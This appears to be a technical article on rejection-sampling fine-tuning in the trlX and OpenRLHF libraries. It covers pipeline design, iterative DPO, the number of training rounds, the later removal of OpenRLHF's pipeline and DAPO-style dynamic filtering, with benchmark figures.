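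Supervised fine-tuning on the dialogues also lowered the 20-billion-parameter model's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 25.9% to 4.1%. The ILQL version, which started from the original model, scored 25.1%. The drop was larger when training covered whole dialogues instead of the responses alone. Rejection sampling may do less harm, because the model trains on its own outputs, but users should run a general benchmark before and after each round.

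### The state of the project

The latest release of trlX is version 0.7.0, from mid-2023. According to ecosyste.ms, the code last changed on 8 January 2024, a month after the conference where the team presented the library. The site's project page shows 337 commits by 57 people, with none in the most recent year it covers. The team had already begun to disperse by January 2024. A biography in Castricato (2023), a talk abstract by one of trlX's creators, lists leading the CarperAI team as a previous job.

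trlX still has many followers. The ecosyste.ms page counts 4,647 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects. SourcePulse's *trlx by CarperAI* page, which marks the project as inactive, shows only seven new ones in 30 days. Stars also measure interest in the whole library, mostly from the period when open tools for PPO were rare. Published results from the rejection trainer are hard to find.

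Anyone who wants to try it should install trlX from the main branch, since version 0.7.0 probably lacks the trainer. Old dependencies are also likely to cause trouble. The 0.7.0 release notes include a change that limits the Transformers library to version 4.27.1, from March 2023, and newer models need later versions. For a new project, it is probably easier to copy the selection function above into a library that is still maintained.

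## OpenRLHF: sampling, scoring and training as separate repeated jobs

OpenRLHF ran rejection sampling fine-tuning as three separate jobs that exchanged files, and a shell script repeated them for each round. The developers had removed this pipeline by May 2026, so it runs only in older releases. The design takes very little code, though, and a user can rebuild it around almost any training library.

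### The three jobs

The first two jobs used a module called `batch_inference`, and the third was the library's ordinary SFT trainer. The script `train_rejection_sampling_llama.sh` connected them:

1. The generation job loads the policy into vLLM, draws N completions for each prompt and writes them to a file.
2. The scoring job loads the reward model with DeepSpeed, a library that spreads large models across GPUs. It scores every completion in the file and writes the best one for each prompt to a second file.
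3. The training job, also under DeepSpeed, fine-tunes the policy on the second file and saves a checkpoint.

The loop then passes the new checkpoint to the generation job. In outline:

```bash
set -e                                  # stop if any job fails
model=starting_model
for round in 1 2 3; do
    generate  "$model" prompts.jsonl "samples_$round.jsonl"
    score     reward_model "samples_$round.jsonl" "best_$round.jsonl"
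    train_sft "$model" "best_$round.jsonl" "checkpoints/round_$round"
    model="checkpoints/round_$round"
done
```

Here `generate`, `score` and `train_sft` stand for the full commands, and three rounds is only an example.

Hu and colleagues (2024) liken this method to those of Llama 2 and RAFT. Like TRL's sampler, it uses no threshold for selection.

The shell script sets N, the temperature, the number of prompts per round, the number of rounds and the learning rate, so those lines are worth checking in the installed release. OpenRLHF's general SFT example uses a learning rate of 5e-6, five times the rate in NVIDIA's rejection sampling tutorial.

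Python started the generation job directly, and DeepSpeed's launcher started the scoring and training jobs, so the pipeline did not need Ray to schedule them. OpenRLHF uses Ray for PPO, where several models have to exchange data throughout training.

### What separate jobs gain and cost

The jobs run one after another, so each can use all the GPUs. OpenRLHF's PPO timings give an idea of how much this matters. Hu and colleagues compared OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier framework, which they tuned and partly repaired before the comparison. The table shows how many seconds each framework took to process 1,024 prompts with Llama 2 models, using 16 GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter model and 32 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

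| Model | Library | Generation | Training | Total, with other stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | DeepSpeed-Chat | 590 | 126 | 855 |
| 7B | OpenRLHF | 263 | 171 | 471 |
| 70B | DeepSpeed-Chat | 3,473 | 3,763 | 10,407 |
| 70B | OpenRLHF | 2,253 | 1,801 | 4,489 |

OpenRLHF was about twice as fast overall, but on the smaller model its training stage was slower. It had given four GPUs each to the policy, the critic and vLLM, and the rest to the reward and reference models. While vLLM generated text, the other GPUs were mostly idle. These speed measurements are the developers' own, and by November 2024 OpenRLHF's README described them as outdated.

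A separate generation job could use all 16 GPUs. If the work divided perfectly and the benchmark drew one completion per prompt, generating 16 completions for each of the 1,024 prompts would take about 18 minutes, compared with 70 minutes on four GPUs.

Because the completions are saved to files, the user can rerun a failed scoring job without generating them again. The user can also score the same completions with a second reward model or try a stricter selection rule.

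The main overhead is loading the policy twice and the reward model once in every round. At 2 gigabytes a second, reading the weights takes about 7 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 70 for a 70-billion one. For comparison, PPO has to send updated weights to vLLM during training, which took 4 and 112 seconds in the benchmark. Starting each program and preparing vLLM adds time, but this matters little if a round then generates for an hour.

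Checkpoints use most of the disk space. A file of 16,000 completions of 1,000 tokens each takes roughly 65 megabytes, while each saved copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes.

Separate jobs also allow some mistakes that a single program would avoid:

- If generation fails and the loop continues, the scoring job may read the previous round's file. The outline above prevents this by stopping on errors and numbering the files.
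- Chat models expect special markers around each message. If the generation job saves prompts with the markers already in place, the training job must not add them again.
- Each training job starts with a new optimiser and a new learning-rate schedule. With 2,048 selected completions and a batch size of 256, one pass makes only eight updates, so the schedule has little time to warm up or decay.

### Iterative DPO: keeping the worst completion too

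OpenRLHF used the same generation and scoring jobs for iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of completions to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. In the iterative version, the scoring job keeps the best and worst of the N completions for each prompt, and a DPO job replaces the SFT job. Prompt A would supply the completions that scored 0.9 and 0.2, and prompt B those that scored 0.35 and 0.1.

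For a best completion $y^+$ and a worst completion $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\phi(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\phi(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model. Training widens the gap between the two completions, relative to the reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. The OpenRLHF documentation page *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for $\beta$.

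DPO can also learn from the worst completion, which rejection sampling discards, without generating any more samples. With N at 16, the best completion has an expected quantile of 0.94 and the worst 0.06, so the reward model will usually have ordered the pair correctly even if its scores are noisy. Unlike SFT, however, DPO needs either a reference model in memory or that model's saved probabilities.

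The DPO loss also depends only on the gap, so it can fall while both completions become less likely. OpenRLHF's `--model.nll_loss_coef` option adds the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred completion, so iterative DPO also trains on rejection sampling's objective.

With right-or-wrong scores, a DPO pair is useful only if the prompt has at least one correct and one wrong completion. If all 16 completions are correct, rejection sampling can still train on one of them, but DPO would learn an arbitrary preference between two correct answers.

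In their paper, Hu and colleagues tested ordinary DPO and PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but they did not test iterative DPO or rejection sampling. GPT-4 compared the answers to 160 prompts. PPO beat the supervised model 63.5% of the time, and DPO beat it 60.1% of the time. They concluded that PPO was better, but the 3.4-point gap is smaller than the standard error of 3.8 points on each figure.

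### How many rounds

Repeating the loop lets the model learn from completions that it could not have produced at the start. It also keeps the training data close to the model's current behaviour, whereas ReST reuses one batch for several training steps. However, each round adds a fixed start-up overhead and can lead the policy to further exploit the reward model's errors.

The classic example of repeated rounds is Llama 2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model. Meta used only rejection sampling until the fourth version, and rejection sampling followed by PPO after that. It also kept collecting human judgements during the project, so it could improve the reward model between versions. A user who repeats the loop with a fixed reward model doesn't get that benefit, so Llama 2 is weak evidence that five rounds would help them.

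At first, Meta's team trained each version only on samples from the one before. The third version got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines, so the team added the best samples from all earlier versions. The loop above has the same weakness, because it trains only on the latest policy's completions. Since the files are numbered, the user can easily apply Meta's fix by joining `best_1.jsonl` and `best_2.jsonl` before the next training job.

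The best sampling temperature also changed as training went on. For one of the models trained with human feedback, Touvron and colleagues found that 1.2 to 1.3 worked best when drawing between 10 and 100 completions, which is above the 0.7 to 1.0 that Lambert reports as common. Training tends to reduce variety, so a later version may need a higher temperature to produce equally varied samples. It therefore makes sense to retest a few temperatures after each round rather than fix one for the whole run.

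*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2024) found that resampling from the updated model was more sample-efficient than relying on the original model's completions, using best-of-32 with 2,048 samples. The paper is mainly about the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities when developers train a model on human preferences. More efficient learning from the reward is therefore not enough reason to continue, and developers should also test each new checkpoint for general ability.

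More recently, a further round of rejection sampling raised the average mathematics score of Keye-VL 1.5 (2025) from 60.37 to 62.24. The model, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, handles text, images and video. This gain may well justify another round when the pipeline is already in place, but one model's result does not show when further rounds stop helping.

A sensible plan for a new project is to run one round, compare the checkpoint with the starting model on held-out prompts, and continue only while the improvement justifies another round. Separate checkpoints make it easy to return to an earlier round. With a fixed sampling budget, running fewer, larger rounds saves start-up time, but more of the training samples then come from an outdated version of the model. If starting the jobs takes ten minutes per round, start-up takes 100 minutes over ten rounds and 30 minutes over three.

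### The removal

OpenRLHF probably removed the pipeline between late January and late May 2026. The 25 January README in a fork of OpenRLHF (a separate copy of the project's code) still lists the scripts for rejection sampling and iterative DPO. By 26 May, OpenRLHF's official README listed neither. The fork may have lagged behind the official code, so the removal could be slightly earlier.

The documentation for version 0.10.2 says the developers removed the `batch_inference` workflows and advises people who need them to install a specific older release. It gives no reason for the removal. One possible factor is that OpenRLHF's reinforcement learning trainer can now place all its models on the same GPUs and free the memory of idle parts. This saves much of the memory that separate jobs saved, without restarting anything.

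To run the original script, a user should download the repository at a release that contains it, then install the matching package and a vLLM version from the same period. Copying only the script into a current installation will fail because of the missing module and the changed command-line settings. According to OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*, version 0.10.2 renamed these settings and no longer accepts the old names. For example, `--pretrain` became `--model.model_name_or_path` in the SFT trainer.

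Rebuilding the loop is usually the better choice. vLLM can generate the samples by itself, and the current SFT trainer can read a file of selected prompts and completions. The user only has to write the scoring and selection code, which can also include a threshold.

### Dynamic filtering

Current versions of OpenRLHF still select by score in one place, an option called dynamic filtering. It runs during online reinforcement learning and follows DAPO, a method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025. DAPO samples several completions for each prompt and drops the whole prompt if they are all correct or all wrong. It then samples more prompts until the batch is full.

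In GRPO, every completion for such a prompt has zero advantage, so these prompts take up space in the batch without teaching the model anything. Dynamic filtering selects whole prompts, rather than selecting among the completions for each prompt as best-of-N does. The table shows the difference for a prompt with eight completions.

| Correct completions | Best-of-8 fine-tuning | GRPO with dynamic filtering |
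|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trains on one wrong completion | Drops the prompt |
| 3 | Trains on one correct completion | Makes the three correct ones more likely and the five wrong ones less likely |
| 8 | Trains on one correct completion | Drops the prompt |

A sample command in OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* generates eight completions for each of 128 prompts and sets a filtering range of 0.0 to 1.0, which drops prompts whose completions are all correct or all wrong. A prompt that the model solves half the time has less than a 1% chance of being dropped. The chance is 43% at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and 92% at 1% or 99%. The filter therefore concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty for the current model, and the selection changes as the model improves.

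This requires extra generation. If every prompt had a 10% success rate, the program would need to try about 225 prompts to fill a batch of 128. It also drops very hard problems most of the time, although it keeps them whenever at least one attempt succeeds.

To use dynamic filtering, the user sets `--algo.dynamic_filtering_enable`, asks for more than one completion per prompt and supplies a reward function or an agent program. For each completion, the reward function can return a reward for training and a separate score between 0 and 1 for filtering. For example, a maths project could filter on correctness alone while training on a reward that also penalises very long answers.

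### Who used it

OpenRLHF as a whole has been widely used in research and teaching. The news list on its package page includes a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1's training on small models at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, a study of reasoning by researchers at MIT and Microsoft, and a 2025 course at Carnegie Mellon University. Other teams have forked it for models that handle images and for groups of cooperating agents.

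These examples mostly concern reinforcement learning, and none mentions rejection sampling. They are good evidence that people used the library, but they give little indication of how many ran this pipeline. The November 2024 README listed rejection sampling as a supported feature, which shows only that it was available.

OpenRLHF has since moved further from best-of-N. In September 2026, it added FlashREINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method for AI agents that draws one completion per prompt.
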